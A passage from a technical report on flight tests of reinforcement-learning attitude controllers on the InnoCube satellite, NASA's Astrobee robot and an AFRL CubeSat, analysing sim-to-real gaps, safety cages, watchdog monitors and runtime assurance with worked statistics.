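The team knew before launch that the wheel-speed readings were unreliable between −350 and 350 rpm, so it trained two networks together, one for the wheels and one that used the magnetorquers to keep the wheels near 500 rpm. Adjusting the wheel speeds this way took more than 2,000 seconds, but at first operators could run experiments only during contact with the ground station, which lasted at most 12 minutes at a time. They flew the wheel network alone, so the wheels had to work in the speed range that the two-network design was meant to avoid.

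The operators had also tightened the safety limits after launch. For the first test, the software clipped the wheels' acceleration to 50 rpm per second, about 15% of the training value. It also limited their speed to 1,000 rpm on two axes and 500 rpm on the long axis, compared with 16,400 rpm in training. Clipping keeps a command within its limit, but it affects the policy in the same way as a weak actuator.

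By simple calculation, a wheel that started from rest and reached 1,000 rpm turns the satellite at about 8°/s around one of its short axes. The satellite can stop from that rate within 12 degrees with the torque available in training, but needs about 80 degrees if the wheel can change speed by only 50 rpm per second. A policy that had learned to time its braking only for strong wheels would start far too late and swing past the target.

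On 30 October, the satellite started 149 degrees from its target and was already turning at 2.9 degrees per second, although every training run had begun at rest. It settled after 114 seconds. The team counts a manoeuvre as settled from the moment the error stays below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds. For the next 276 seconds, until the recording ended, no axis was more than 0.7 degrees off target. The error in pitch averaged 0.44 degrees, so the policy left a small lasting offset.

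This is good evidence that the policy tolerated much weaker wheels than it had trained with, at least from this starting state. But it was only one manoeuvre, and the team retrained the policy with the new limits before the later experiments rather than rely on the result.

### Retraining, and what the team left out on purpose

Retraining penalized the policy for turning the satellite faster than 10°/s about any axis, half the rate at which the satellite would shut the controller down. A second penalty discouraged abrupt changes of torque, because the team thought the policy might otherwise avoid the rate penalty by switching the wheels rapidly back and forth. Retraining took a billion one-second steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight.

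The team chose not to add the wheel problems to the simulator. It could have measured them in orbit and modelled them, but it wanted to see how the policy handled conditions that it had never met. The December flights therefore provide direct evidence on this question:

- On 8 December, one wheel ignored its commands for several seconds near zero speed and then jumped. This happened twice in the same manoeuvre, and the satellite needed 132 seconds to settle.
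- On 13 December, the three wheels began to respond one after another following a random delay. The satellite was also turning at 6.2°/s about its long axis, above the 5°/s limit in training. It settled in 58 seconds.
- On 15 December, a wheel's speed reading jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's attitude did not change, so the wheel itself had not sped up.

*LeLaR* attributes these successes to the training procedure and reward design, which let the policy generalize. Feedback alone may also explain them. Each second, the policy receives the current error and issues a new command, so a wheel that starts late only delays the manoeuvre. The satellite's conventional controller used the same wheels and also brought the satellite close to its target. The team did not fly a policy trained without dynamics randomization for comparison, so the flights don't show how much the varied training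 conditions contributed.

The task also tolerated delay. A satellite that drifts for 20 seconds can still begin the same turn from its new attitude, but a vehicle in re-entry or centimetres from a docking port may have no time to recover.

### The same turn, in orbit and in simulation

Once the operators could upload lists of commands, they ran experiments of up to 15 minutes without ground contact. On 17 December, the satellite performed seven manoeuvres in a row. The first began from its current attitude, about 27 degrees from the target, and the other six were identical turns of 120 degrees. Between turns, the operators overwrote the satellite's estimate of its attitude so that it appeared to be 120 degrees off target again without having to turn back.

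The team then simulated all seven manoeuvres from the recorded starting attitude and rate of turn. Settling times are in seconds:

| Manoeuvre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In orbit | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 |
| In simulation | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 |

On average, the manoeuvres took almost twice as long in orbit as in the simulator. Their durations also varied much more. Six identical turns took between 36 and 38 seconds in the simulator but between 44 and 96 seconds in orbit. If a planner had relied on the simulator and scheduled a photograph 40 seconds after each command, every photograph would have been taken before the turn was complete.

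The simulator predicted accuracy after settling well, although it predicted the settling time badly. The largest error on any axis was 0.91 degrees in orbit and 0.87 degrees in simulation. This difference in predictive quality would be expected if the wheel behaviour missing from the simulator mainly interrupts the turn. It also means that the gap between simulation and reality has to be measured separately for each requirement.

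A more varied set of six manoeuvres on 15 December gave a similar result. The first was a turn of about 50 degrees, and the others covered 120 to 180 degrees around different axes. They took 52 to 124 seconds in orbit, averaging 87 seconds, compared with an average of 50 in simulation. The simulation average uses 96 seconds for one manoeuvre, based on the paper's timestamps, although the paper gives its duration as 66 seconds. That manoeuvre was the only one of the 13 that finished faster in orbit.

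### Comparison with the conventional controller

InnoCube's regular controller is a proportional–derivative (PD) controller, like the one on the single-axis satellite at the start of this report. The operators gave it the same two lists of manoeuvres. It met the team's 15-second settling criterion in three of the seven repeated manoeuvres and two of the six varied ones, while the RL policy met it in all 13. In three of the five manoeuvres where it met the criterion, the PD controller later drifted out of the 1-degree limit, with errors of up to 2.6 degrees about the long axis. The policy stayed within the limit every time. The PD controller needed a looser limit of 1.8 degrees to settle in every repeated manoeuvre and 2 degrees for the varied ones. Its movements were smoother than those of the policy, which used the wheels more aggressively.

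A difference of 13 to 5 is unlikely to be luck, but it is weak evidence about RL and PD control in general. *LeLaR* presents the results as context rather than a direct performance comparison. Engineers had tuned the PD controller by hand for a mission that needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees, whereas the policy's reward rises sharply within about 1 degree of the target, the same limit that the comparison uses. Kunapuli and colleagues had found this kind of advantage in earlier drone comparisons.

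The published gains also suggest a specific reason for the PD controller's errors. For a small error of $\theta$ radians about the long axis, it commands a wheel acceleration of

$$0.2\times 670\times\frac{\theta}{2}=67\,\theta$$

in rpm per second, if the gains use the same unit as the wheel limits. The smallest torque that a wheel can produce, 0.000015 N·m, corresponds to about 2.5 rpm per second. The command falls below this when the error is less than about 2.2 degrees, so the wheel may stop responding before the satellite reaches its target. On the other two axes, where the gain is five times as high, the same happens at about 0.4 degrees.

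The flight data fit this explanation. The average error about the long axis exceeded 1.3 degrees in six of the 13 manoeuvres, whereas the averages about the other axes never exceeded 0.52 degrees. The policy had trained in a simulator that included the minimum torque, and its stronger commands could overcome that minimum. A higher gain or the integral term of a PID controller might have given much of the same benefit, but the team did not test either.

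### The safety cage

During every experiment, a separate program called the Safety Cage, named after an architecture in the ECSS handbook, could stop the policy. The engineers based its design on a failure-mode analysis. Their main concern was that a malfunctioning controller would spin the satellite faster than 20°/s, which could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and make the solar panels less effective.

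The cage has two parts. Adjustable limits restrict the wheels' torque and speed, and thus how fast they can turn the satellite. A monitor runs alongside the controller and compares the satellite's measurements with rules set by operators. If a value exceeds its limit, the monitor disables the controller. The satellite then sends no commands to its actuators, and after a while it switches the wheels off. Only an operator can restart the experiment.

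A short calculation shows why both parts are necessary. A wheel's full momentum could spin the satellite about its long axis at roughly 175°/s. The later speed limit of 700 rpm reduces this to about 24°/s, so the monitor still has to catch rates between 20 and 24°/s.

The monitor never intervened during the experiments, so the policy stayed within the limits, but the flights did not show how the cage would handle a real failure. The monitor also checks only for dangerous motion. A policy that slowly turned the satellite to the wrong attitude would stay within the speed and torque limits. A gyroscope fault could give wrong readings to both the policy and the turn-rate check, although the limit on wheel speed would still apply.

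Switching the controller off is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and gains energy even while it tumbles. Most of the vehicles in earlier sections cannot safely switch theirs off. The re-entry vehicle would probably be lost if it stopped steering, so it needs a working backup controller rather than an idle mode. *LeLaR* calls for more research on formal verification to complement the cage.

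### How much of the envelope the flights covered

The two lists of December manoeuvres contain 13 successes and no failures. If the manoeuvres were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 21%. But they were far from independent, because all 13 took place within two 15-minute sessions on one satellite with one set of wheels. The repeated turns tested the controller against several samples of the wheels' random behaviour, but against only one inertia, one magnetic moment and one gyroscope.

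The flights also did not test the edges of the training range. InnoCube's inertia was close to its estimate, so the policy never turned a satellite that was 15% harder or easier to turn than estimated. Evidence of how the policy performs at those values still comes only from simulation.

The reported accuracy also leaves out drift caused by gyroscope bias, because InnoCube measured its attitude relative to the start of each manoeuvre. If any bias remained, the controller would turn the satellite to follow the faulty estimate, so the recorded error would stay small while the true attitude drifted. A bias of 0.098°/s, one standard deviation in training on the worst axis, would cause a drift of about 10 degrees in 100 seconds while the recorded error stayed below 1 degree. The real bias after calibration may have been much smaller, but the satellite had no accurate external reference to check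 it. The results therefore support the claim that the policy follows its attitude estimate closely, but do not establish how accurately it could point a camera at a star.

In January 2026, the satellite was still fully functional. According to the University of Würzburg's *One year in space* (2026), the team planned further AI attitude experiments until the project's end in June. The next goal was to let the policy manage the wheels' speed with the magnetorquers, which the short ground contacts had ruled out earlier.

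### Astrobee: training for an unknown payload

NRL's policy had to control position as well as attitude. Astrobee measures about 30 cm on each side and uses electric fans to move through the station. The policy receives the robot's velocity, rate of turn, and distance and rotation from the goal, then computes a force and a torque. It replaced the robot's standard controller while the rest of NASA's software stayed the same.

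In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) explain that they varied the robot's mass during training because nobody knew in advance whether the robot on the station would carry a payload. They also used a curriculum of 22 increasingly difficult levels. At the first level, the robot had a mass of 9.1 kg and always had to reach the same point without turning. Later levels gradually introduced variations of up to 1.5 m along each axis, different orientations, and a mass up to 1.5 kg above or below normal. The mass varied by only 0.5 kg until the last two levels. (One table in the paper labels the same policy ±2 kg.)

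The team compared three policies in 10,000 simulated environments for each of ten random seeds. A run succeeded if the robot came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its goal.

| Policy | Normal mass | Mass ±2 kg | Mass ±9.1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 9.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Curriculum, mass up to ±1.5 kg (flown) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Curriculum, mass up to ±9.1 kg | 95.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

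Changing the robot's mass made surprisingly little difference, even though the widest test included a robot with almost no mass. The loose limits on position and orientation probably helped. The policy trained without a curriculum failed nine times out of ten even at normal mass, so the gradual training mattered far more than the mass range. The policy that flew still failed in 8% of runs at normal mass. That failure rate would be unacceptable for an unsupervised spacecraft, but Astrobee had a conventional controller in reserve.

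The team used NASA's Astrobee simulator to compare the flown policy with the standard controller. They reduced the robot's mass by 2 kg and by 7 kg and had it undock by moving 0.5 m away from its port. With 7 kg less, the standard controller began to oscillate but still performed about as well as the flown policy. As with InnoCube, it would be wrong to assume that the standard controller cannot tolerate a different mass.

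Ground tests followed at NASA's Ames Research Center, where a copy of the robot floats on air bearings over a granite table, free to move in two directions and turn about one axis. The robot completed its manoeuvres with and without its robotic arm attached, so the tests covered two real masses. It drifted sideways and rotated slightly, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the limits for success. The tests also confirmed that the network would fit on the flight computer.

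### Seven minutes on the space station

Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the flight in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. The team had about seven minutes for it. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees one way and back, moved another 0.5 m, and flew to a point in front of its dock. Its first attempt to dock failed. It returned to the same point and docked on the second attempt, which an operator had started and which continued while the radio link was down.

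The undocking fell somewhat short of 0.5 m but was accurate enough to count as a success. Chapin and colleagues state that the policy performed worse than the standard controller, both in flight and in the earlier tests. The flight comparison uses an idealized simulation of the standard controller that leaves out the station's real conditions, so the true difference may be smaller.

One failure in eight manoeuvres is compatible with a failure probability of up to 47%, by the formula from the section on asteroid landing. It is also compatible with the 8% failure rate from simulation, since a policy with that rate would fail at least once in eight attempts about half the time. But this agreement may be a coincidence. The team could not determine the cause of the failed docking from the data, but suspects that the robot misjudged its position, possibly because of the station's movement. Neither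 paper describes training with errors of this kind.

The backup worked during the failed docking. When the position error exceeded a limit set for the RL policy, the robot's software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. Fabisch and colleagues proposed this arrangement for re-entry, and here it handled a real failure rather than a simulated one. It was an easy case, however, because the robot moves slowly and can stop anywhere in the cabin. The standard controller also relies on the robot's estimate of its position, so a badly wrong estimate could have made both controllers respond incorrectly.

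Stewart and colleagues believe that the policies they tested only in simulation would also have worked on the station if there had been time. The flight gives limited support for this because it involved one policy, one robot and eight short manoeuvres. Chapin and colleagues are more cautious about what the test means for expensive spacecraft. They point out that engineers can analyze conventional control methods mathematically, which is vital for a satellite costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and that RL does not yet offer the same level of formal verification. They present the flight as a demonstration of feasibility and leave "verifiable safety guarantees" to future research.

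## A US research satellite: ground tests, flight and onboard monitors

In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) made public a flight in which an RL-trained network steered a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of six 10 cm cubes. AFRL and The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organization, had first tested the network on the ground in several stages. During the flight, two onboard monitors recorded how they would have responded to the network's commands.

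AFRL (2026) announced the flight on 28 July. Operators uploaded the network to a satellite already in orbit, and within a single orbit it controlled the satellite's orientation without human intervention. AFRL says only that the flight was recent, and Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the test programme, give no date either.

The news site Infobae called the flight the first time an AI system had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, a claim AFRL itself does not make. The claim is hard to defend because the Würzburg team had already claimed a first for its satellite, which Hobbs and colleagues themselves list among the early experiments. NASA also launched Deep Space One in 1998 with a planning program called Remote Agent, which controlled the spacecraft unsupervised for a combined 24 hours, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy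 for Responsible Space Program*.

### Two requirements that can conflict

The satellite had to point a sensor in a target direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The sensor is fixed to the satellite's body, so aiming it means turning the whole satellite. The target direction is constant in Hill's frame, a coordinate system that travels with the satellite. One axis points away from the Earth, another points along the direction of flight, and the third is at right angles to the orbit. In this frame the Sun appears to circle the satellite once per orbit. At an altitude of 500 km an orbit takes about 94 minutes, so the Sun moves up to 4 degrees a minute.

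The network issues target orientations, called waypoints, at the upper layer of control, and a conventional controller drives the reaction wheels. *VSCL Students Present at 2026 AIAA SciTech Forum* (McQuinn, 2026) describes the study behind the network, which examined how the choice of observations and actions affects such a network's performance.

The team scored the flight against two limits. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of the target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. If $\psi$ is the angle between the target direction and the Sun, the sensor can get at most $\psi+30^\circ$ away from the Sun without breaking the pointing limit. Both limits can therefore hold only if

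$$\psi+30^\circ\geq 45^\circ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi\geq 15^\circ$$

When the Sun is closer than 15 degrees to the target direction, no controller can meet both requirements. If the Sun passes straight across the target, this conflict lasts about eight minutes. A test plan has to state which requirement takes priority during that time, or testers will count an unavoidable miss as a failure of the network. Here, avoiding the Sun clearly took priority.

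### From textbook equations to orbit

Each test stage replaced part of the simulation with something real:

| Stage | Real components | What it can reveal | Tests before flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | None | Poor training, weak regions of the envelope | Thousands |
| Detailed simulation | None | Effects of actuator limits and other subsystems | Not reported |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Flight processor | Errors in timing, messages and software | 10 |
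| Hardware-in-the-loop | Flight processor, attitude control board, reaction wheels | Problems between real components | 8 |

The team trained and stress-tested the network on the simple simulation, the textbook model. For the detailed simulation, they modelled the satellite in Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator. Hobbs and colleagues do not expect a network to be perfect at the simple stage, but they say it should pass basic checks before a team spends money on hardware.

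Basilisk also simulated the satellite in the processor tests. In the hardware tests, a copy of the satellite's attitude control board sat between the flight processor and the simulation. The board received the commands as it would in orbit and drove a set of reaction wheels.

The team did not measure the torque the wheels actually produced, so a wheel that delivered less than expected could have gone unnoticed. They also did not inject faults into sensors or actuators, and the tests therefore provide no evidence about how the network performs with a broken wheel.

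The team also skipped robotic emulation, in which robotic arms, drones or air bearings reproduce the satellite's motion in a laboratory. Emulation is most useful for testing cameras and resistance to noise. This network did not process images, so the team saw little to gain. Emulation can also magnify positioning errors. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, an arm that is 1 cm out of place adds an error of 10 metres.

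### Commands that came too often

The processor tests revealed that the network was sending new waypoints before the satellite had settled after the last one, and that the software was calculating the waypoints incorrectly. The team lowered the command frequency and corrected the calculation before the flight.

The single-axis satellite from the first section illustrates the timing problem. With an inertia of 10 kg·m², its oscillation decays at a rate of $d/(2I)=0.07$ per second. About half of the oscillation remains ten seconds after a command, and less than 2% after a minute. A network that issues a new target every ten seconds would therefore do so before the satellite had settled from the previous one. If the inertia quadruples, 35% of the oscillation remains even after a minute. A suitable interval thus depends on the operating conditions, and a team should test it with the largest inertia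 in the envelope as well as the expected one.

Hobbs and colleagues do not explain what was wrong with the waypoint calculation, but a related experiment shows what an error of this kind can do in orbit. In *Learning in Orbit* (2026), Lupu, Grauer and colleagues from the California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation used a neural network to find the Moon in thermal images and point a 6U CubeSat at it. The network learned from labelled images, not by RL. The team had mistakenly set the control gain to 2, so when the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the satellite turned by 20 pixels.

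The effect of this gain $g$ depends on delay. Suppose each correction is based on an image that is one step old, and the satellite completes every turn within a step. The error $e$ then follows

$$e_{k+1}=e_k-g\,e_{k-1}$$

For gains $g$ above 0.25, the error oscillates, and on average its size changes by a factor of $\sqrt{g}$ per step. It grows by 41% per step at a gain of 2 and shrinks by 29% at 0.5. At a gain of 1, which would be perfect without the delay, the oscillation never dies out.

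The flight results follow this pattern, although the real delays were more complicated. With a gain of 1, the estimated position of the Moon still swung across 1,482 pixels horizontally within 30 seconds, compared with 34 pixels with a gain of 0.5. The team had also switched off a smoothing filter between these two runs, which probably helped, because smoothing adds delay. They found the wrong gain only during the flight experiments. A closed-loop ground test with realistic delays would probably have exposed it, but a test that only checked whether the network could find the Moon would not have.

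Ground tests did catch another fault in that project. The computer lost power about 30 seconds into a training run on an engineering model. An earlier power test had used repeated matrix multiplication, which draws more power on average than training. But training caused short spikes in current that exceeded what the satellite could supply. The team solved the problem by limiting the computer to 15 watts instead of 20. Hardware tests should therefore run the actual flight software, not a substitute that seems more demanding.

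### What eight hardware tests can establish

Eight tests cannot cover the full range of operating conditions. Even if all eight succeeded under randomly drawn conditions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability would be 31%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require 2,995 runs without a failure. If each run lasted one orbit, this would take about 195 days of continuous testing on a single bench, and the team would have to start again after every change to the network.

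Engineers can use the tests to check the simulator instead. They run the same mission on the hardware and in simulation and measure how far the results differ. Let $\phi_{\text{sim}}$ be the smallest angle between the sensor and the Sun in a simulated mission, and $\phi_{\text{real}}$ the smallest angle in the same mission on the real satellite. If the two never differ by more than $\delta$, every real violation must appear in the simulator as an angle below $45^\circ+\delta$. If they sometimes differ by more,

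$$P(\phi_{\text{real}}<45^\circ)\;\leq\;P(\phi_{\text{sim}}<45^\circ+\delta)+P(|\phi_{\text{real}}-\phi_{\text{sim}}|>\delta)$$

The team can estimate the probability that $\phi_{\text{sim}}$ is too small by running thousands of simulations. If $\delta$ were 5 degrees, for example, the team would count a simulated mission as a failure whenever the sensor came within 50 degrees of the Sun.

Eight hardware tests are too few to show statistically that large differences from the simulator are rare. Even if the results differed by less than 5 degrees in all eight, the probability of a larger difference could still be as high as 31%. Reducing that upper limit to 1% would take 299 such tests. In practice, engineers also rely on physics. If they can trace the difference to a delay in the control board, they can add the delay to the simulator, vary it over a plausible range, and use the remaining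 tests to check whether the difference has gone.

Eight tests drawn at random would probably all cover ordinary conditions, but a difference is more likely to show up in large turns, fast starting rotations and close approaches of the Sun, which put more strain on the model. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for future missions: rapid repetition in simple simulation, processor tests for timing and interfaces, and hardware tests only for high-risk scenarios or the final flight design.

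### The flight and the simulations that matched it

In orbit, the network kept the sensor close to the target direction while the Sun was far away and turned it away when the Sun approached. The sensor never came within 45 degrees of the Sun. But from about 1,250 seconds into the test, it was more than 30 degrees from its target, so the satellite no longer met the pointing requirement.

Whether a better controller could have avoided the miss depends on $\psi$. If the Sun came within 15 degrees of the target direction, the miss was unavoidable and the network was correct to turn the sensor off target. If the Sun stayed farther away, the network turned the sensor away more than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues call the manoeuvre correct but do not give the smallest value of $\psi$.

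The simple simulation, the processor tests and the hardware tests all agreed closely with the flight. The attitude differed by less than 5 degrees most of the time. The differences were largest while the satellite was settling after a big turn, the phase that the Würzburg simulator had also predicted worst.

The team obtained these results after the flight by rerunning the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting conditions and comparing those runs with the flight data, so the results were not forecasts. This was reasonable because nobody can know a satellite's exact orientation and rate of turn days in advance. The comparison shows that the models reproduce the satellite's motion from a known start. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground testing "can accurately predict on-orbit behavior", which is a somewhat stronger claim than the comparison supports.

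A team could test a forecast by simulating the mission before launch from a thousand plausible starting states and publishing the range of results. If the flight then left the range that contained 95% of the simulations, the model or the assumed starting states would be wrong. The comparison would also test whether the team had chosen realistic operating conditions, which rerunning the simulation with measured conditions cannot do.

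Feedback also makes the agreement weaker evidence for the model. The same network steered towards the same target in orbit and in simulation, so the sensor would have ended up pointing in roughly the same direction even if the simulated wheels had been somewhat too strong. Turn rates are more sensitive to such an error, and they also largely matched, apart from small differences in settling and noise. Their agreement is better evidence for the model than the agreement in pointing angles.

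The comparison covers one healthy satellite and one pass of the Sun. It provides no information about a satellite with a weak wheel or a different inertia.

### The watchdog: a miss in familiar conditions

On most spacecraft, a watchdog is a timer that restarts the computer when the software hangs. On the CubeSat that tracked the Moon, the lowest-priority task had to reset the timer at least every ten seconds. The AI watchdog on AFRL's flight was instead meant to estimate whether the network was about to perform badly.

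The Aerospace Corporation's watchdog, BetterNet, uses the network's activations, which are the numbers its hidden layers pass on while calculating a command. Engineers recorded the activations during detailed simulations, along with whether the satellite met its two requirements. They fitted a statistical model to these records so that it could estimate, from new activations, the probability that the satellite will meet both requirements. The model also calculates an outlier score, which is high when the activations are unlike those in the simulations.

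When the team applied the model to the flight data, predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the miss. The outlier score stayed low throughout. The satellite was therefore in conditions the simulations had covered, and BetterNet had learned from them to predict poor performance there. A monitor that only detects unfamiliar conditions, like the one proposed for the re-entry vehicle, would have given no warning.

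A warning of almost six minutes is useful, but one event cannot show how reliable the watchdog is. Hobbs and colleagues do not define a threshold at which it would have raised an alarm, or report how often its prediction falls when nothing goes wrong. In an earlier demonstration with satellite images, BetterNet caught nine out of ten bad estimates of another object's position and orientation, according to the magazine Aerospace America. Suppose it also detected 90% of control problems, with a false alarm in 5% of trouble-free periods. If 1% of periods contained a problem, the share of alarms that were genuine would be

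$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.05}\approx 15\%$$

An operator who switched to a backup at every alarm would do so without need more than five times out of six.

The Sun's motion also made this miss easy to predict. In 350 seconds the Sun moves up to 22 degrees in Hill's frame, so a table of Sun positions could have given the same warning hours in advance. A harder test of BetterNet would be a problem that does not follow from the geometry, such as a wheel that slowly loses torque. The team would have to compare BetterNet's predictions with those of a simple rule based on the Sun's angle.

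BetterNet's prediction combines the two requirements, so a low value doesn't show which one is at risk. Here the satellite was about to lose its target while the sensor remained safe, and the best response was to do nothing. If the value had fallen because the sensor was about to face the Sun, the satellite would have needed to turn away immediately.

### Runtime assurance: switching and filtering

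Runtime assurance checks each command and can change it. The two main designs are switching systems and filters. A switching system hands control to a backup controller when it predicts a violation. The backup may perform a single protective manoeuvre, such as turning the solar panels to the Sun and contacting the ground, or it may be a simpler controller that completes the mission. A filter keeps the network in control but changes its commands as little as possible.

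Filters often use a barrier function, the kind of safety certificate discussed in the section on docking. For the Sun limit, let $\phi$ be the current angle between the sensor and the Sun, and let

$$B=\phi-45^\circ$$

The sensor is safe as long as $B\geq 0$. The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\dot{B}\geq-\kappa B$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that the engineers choose. With $\kappa=0.02$ per second, a sensor 65 degrees from the Sun may approach it by at most 0.4 degrees per second. At 50 degrees the limit is 0.1 degrees per second, and at 45 degrees the sensor may not come any closer. The condition implies $B(t)\geq B(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so a margin that starts above zero never reaches it.

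At every step, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

$$\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{\text{RL}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot{B}(x,u)\geq-\kappa B(x)$$

where $u_{\text{RL}}$ is the network's command, $u$ the command that the satellite carries out and $x$ its state. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The example assumes that the satellite can change its rate of turn instantly. In reality the wheels need time to slow the turn, and engineers have to choose $\kappa$ or extend $B$ to allow for this. If the satellite is turning at 0.4 degrees per second, wheels that can slow it by 0.008 degrees per second each second stop it within 10 degrees. Wheels a quarter as strong need 40 degrees. Suppose the filter starts braking at full strength when the sensor is 65 degrees from the Sun, with a margin of 20 degrees. With the weaker wheels, the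 sensor would still stop 25 degrees from the Sun, well inside the forbidden zone.

AFRL had worked on larger systems of this kind in an earlier programme for satellites that inspect other satellites. Hobbs and colleagues describe simulations with 14 constraints on motion, power, temperature and surrounding objects. A filter enforced the constraints that the team could write as barrier functions, and a switching system handled others, such as fuel use. In the same programme, networks trained with runtime assurance active and no penalty for its interventions came to depend on it to handle risky states. A team that trains this way should also test the network with the assurance switched off.

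The network's position in the control system limits what runtime assurance can do. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a system with access only to waypoints can switch controllers or change the targets, but cannot directly limit torque or speed. A check at this level also has to predict the whole turn to each target, which requires a model of the controller that carries out the turn. For example, if the sensor points 60 degrees to the left of the Sun and the next target is 60 degrees to the right, both orientations are safe, but the shortest turn between them sweeps the sensor across the Sun.

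### Monitors without authority

On AFRL's flight, both the watchdog and the runtime assurance ran in "shadow mode": they observed the network and recorded their responses but could not intervene. The network therefore kept the sensor away from the Sun without help. The published evidence covers only one watchdog prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues do not specify whether the watchdog scores they plot were calculated on board or afterwards from flight data. They leave the runtime assurance results to a later paper.

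Shadow mode is a sensible first step because it can reveal false alarms, late warnings and software that is too slow for the flight processor, without the risk that a faulty monitor turns the satellite the wrong way. But it has the same weakness that the team criticizes in tests with recorded data. If the runtime assurance had changed a command at 1,000 seconds, the satellite would have moved differently, and the later measurements would no longer apply. To find out whether the intervention would have worked, the team would have to simulate the rest of the mission from that point with the runtime assurance in control.

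### Can monitors make up for incomplete testing?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that many valuable missions will remain too risky without mature runtime assurance, and that monitors let teams safely test a network near its limits, where tests yield the most useful data.

The statistics support this argument to some extent. A mission is lost only if the network does something dangerous and the monitor fails to prevent the consequences:

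$$P_{\text{loss}}=P_{\text{danger}}\times P_{\text{miss}}$$

where $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the monitor's failure rate in the dangerous cases. To show directly that the loss rate is below 0.1%, a team needs 2,995 runs without a loss. Alternatively, it could show that the network is dangerous in less than 1% of missions, which takes 299 clean runs, and that the monitor fails in less than 10% of dangerous cases, which takes 29 successful rescues. That is 328 runs, about a ninth as many. (Each result has its own 5% risk of a wrong pass, so the overall confidence may be only 90%.) Stress testing could supply the dangerous cases.

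But the 29 cases have to resemble the dangers the satellite will face in flight. If the simulated sensors are perfect, none of the cases will include a wrong attitude estimate, which could mislead both the network and the monitor. Suppose such errors cause 30% of the network's dangerous commands, and the monitor misses all of these and 10% of the rest. The monitor then misses 37% of dangerous commands overall, and the loss rate is 0.37% instead of 0.1%.

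The monitors in this experiment depend on models and sensors. BetterNet learned from the detailed simulator, so it cannot have learned how the network performs under conditions the simulator omits. Its outlier score may reveal such a condition, but only once the condition changes the network's observations enough to affect its activations. The barrier condition depends on the assumed strength of the wheels and the estimated angle to the Sun. If the attitude estimate is 10 degrees wrong, a filter that enforces a 45-degree limit may let the sensor come within 35 degrees of the Sun.

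A mathematical check of the monitor removes some of these concerns. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a learned control system for deep-space missions, with a runtime shield that enforces nine formal rules. A program called Kind 2 verified that the shield's predictions are sound. Such a proof is more feasible for a small monitor than for a large network, but it applies only to the spacecraft as modelled. A weak wheel or a biased gyroscope can still invalidate its assumptions.

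Engineers can reduce the dependence by giving the monitor its own information. A separate Sun sensor, for example, would measure the angle to the Sun directly, so an error in the main attitude estimate would not affect both systems. Some safeguards need hardly any information and no model of how the satellite turns. The satellite that tracked the Moon has nearly omnidirectional antennas and can contact the ground in any orientation. Its main computer can always restart from a protected copy of the original software, and it switches the experiments off when battery voltages or temperatures pass set limits. These safeguards protect the satellite but not the observation, and they would react too late to keep a sensitive camera from facing the Sun.

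Monitors therefore reduce the number of tests the network needs, but they also need testing under the same range of conditions. AFRL and The Aerospace Corporation already have a suitable test bench, but they have not yet implemented fault injection, which would show whether the runtime assurance still protects the sensor when a wheel is weak or a gyroscope reading is wrong.
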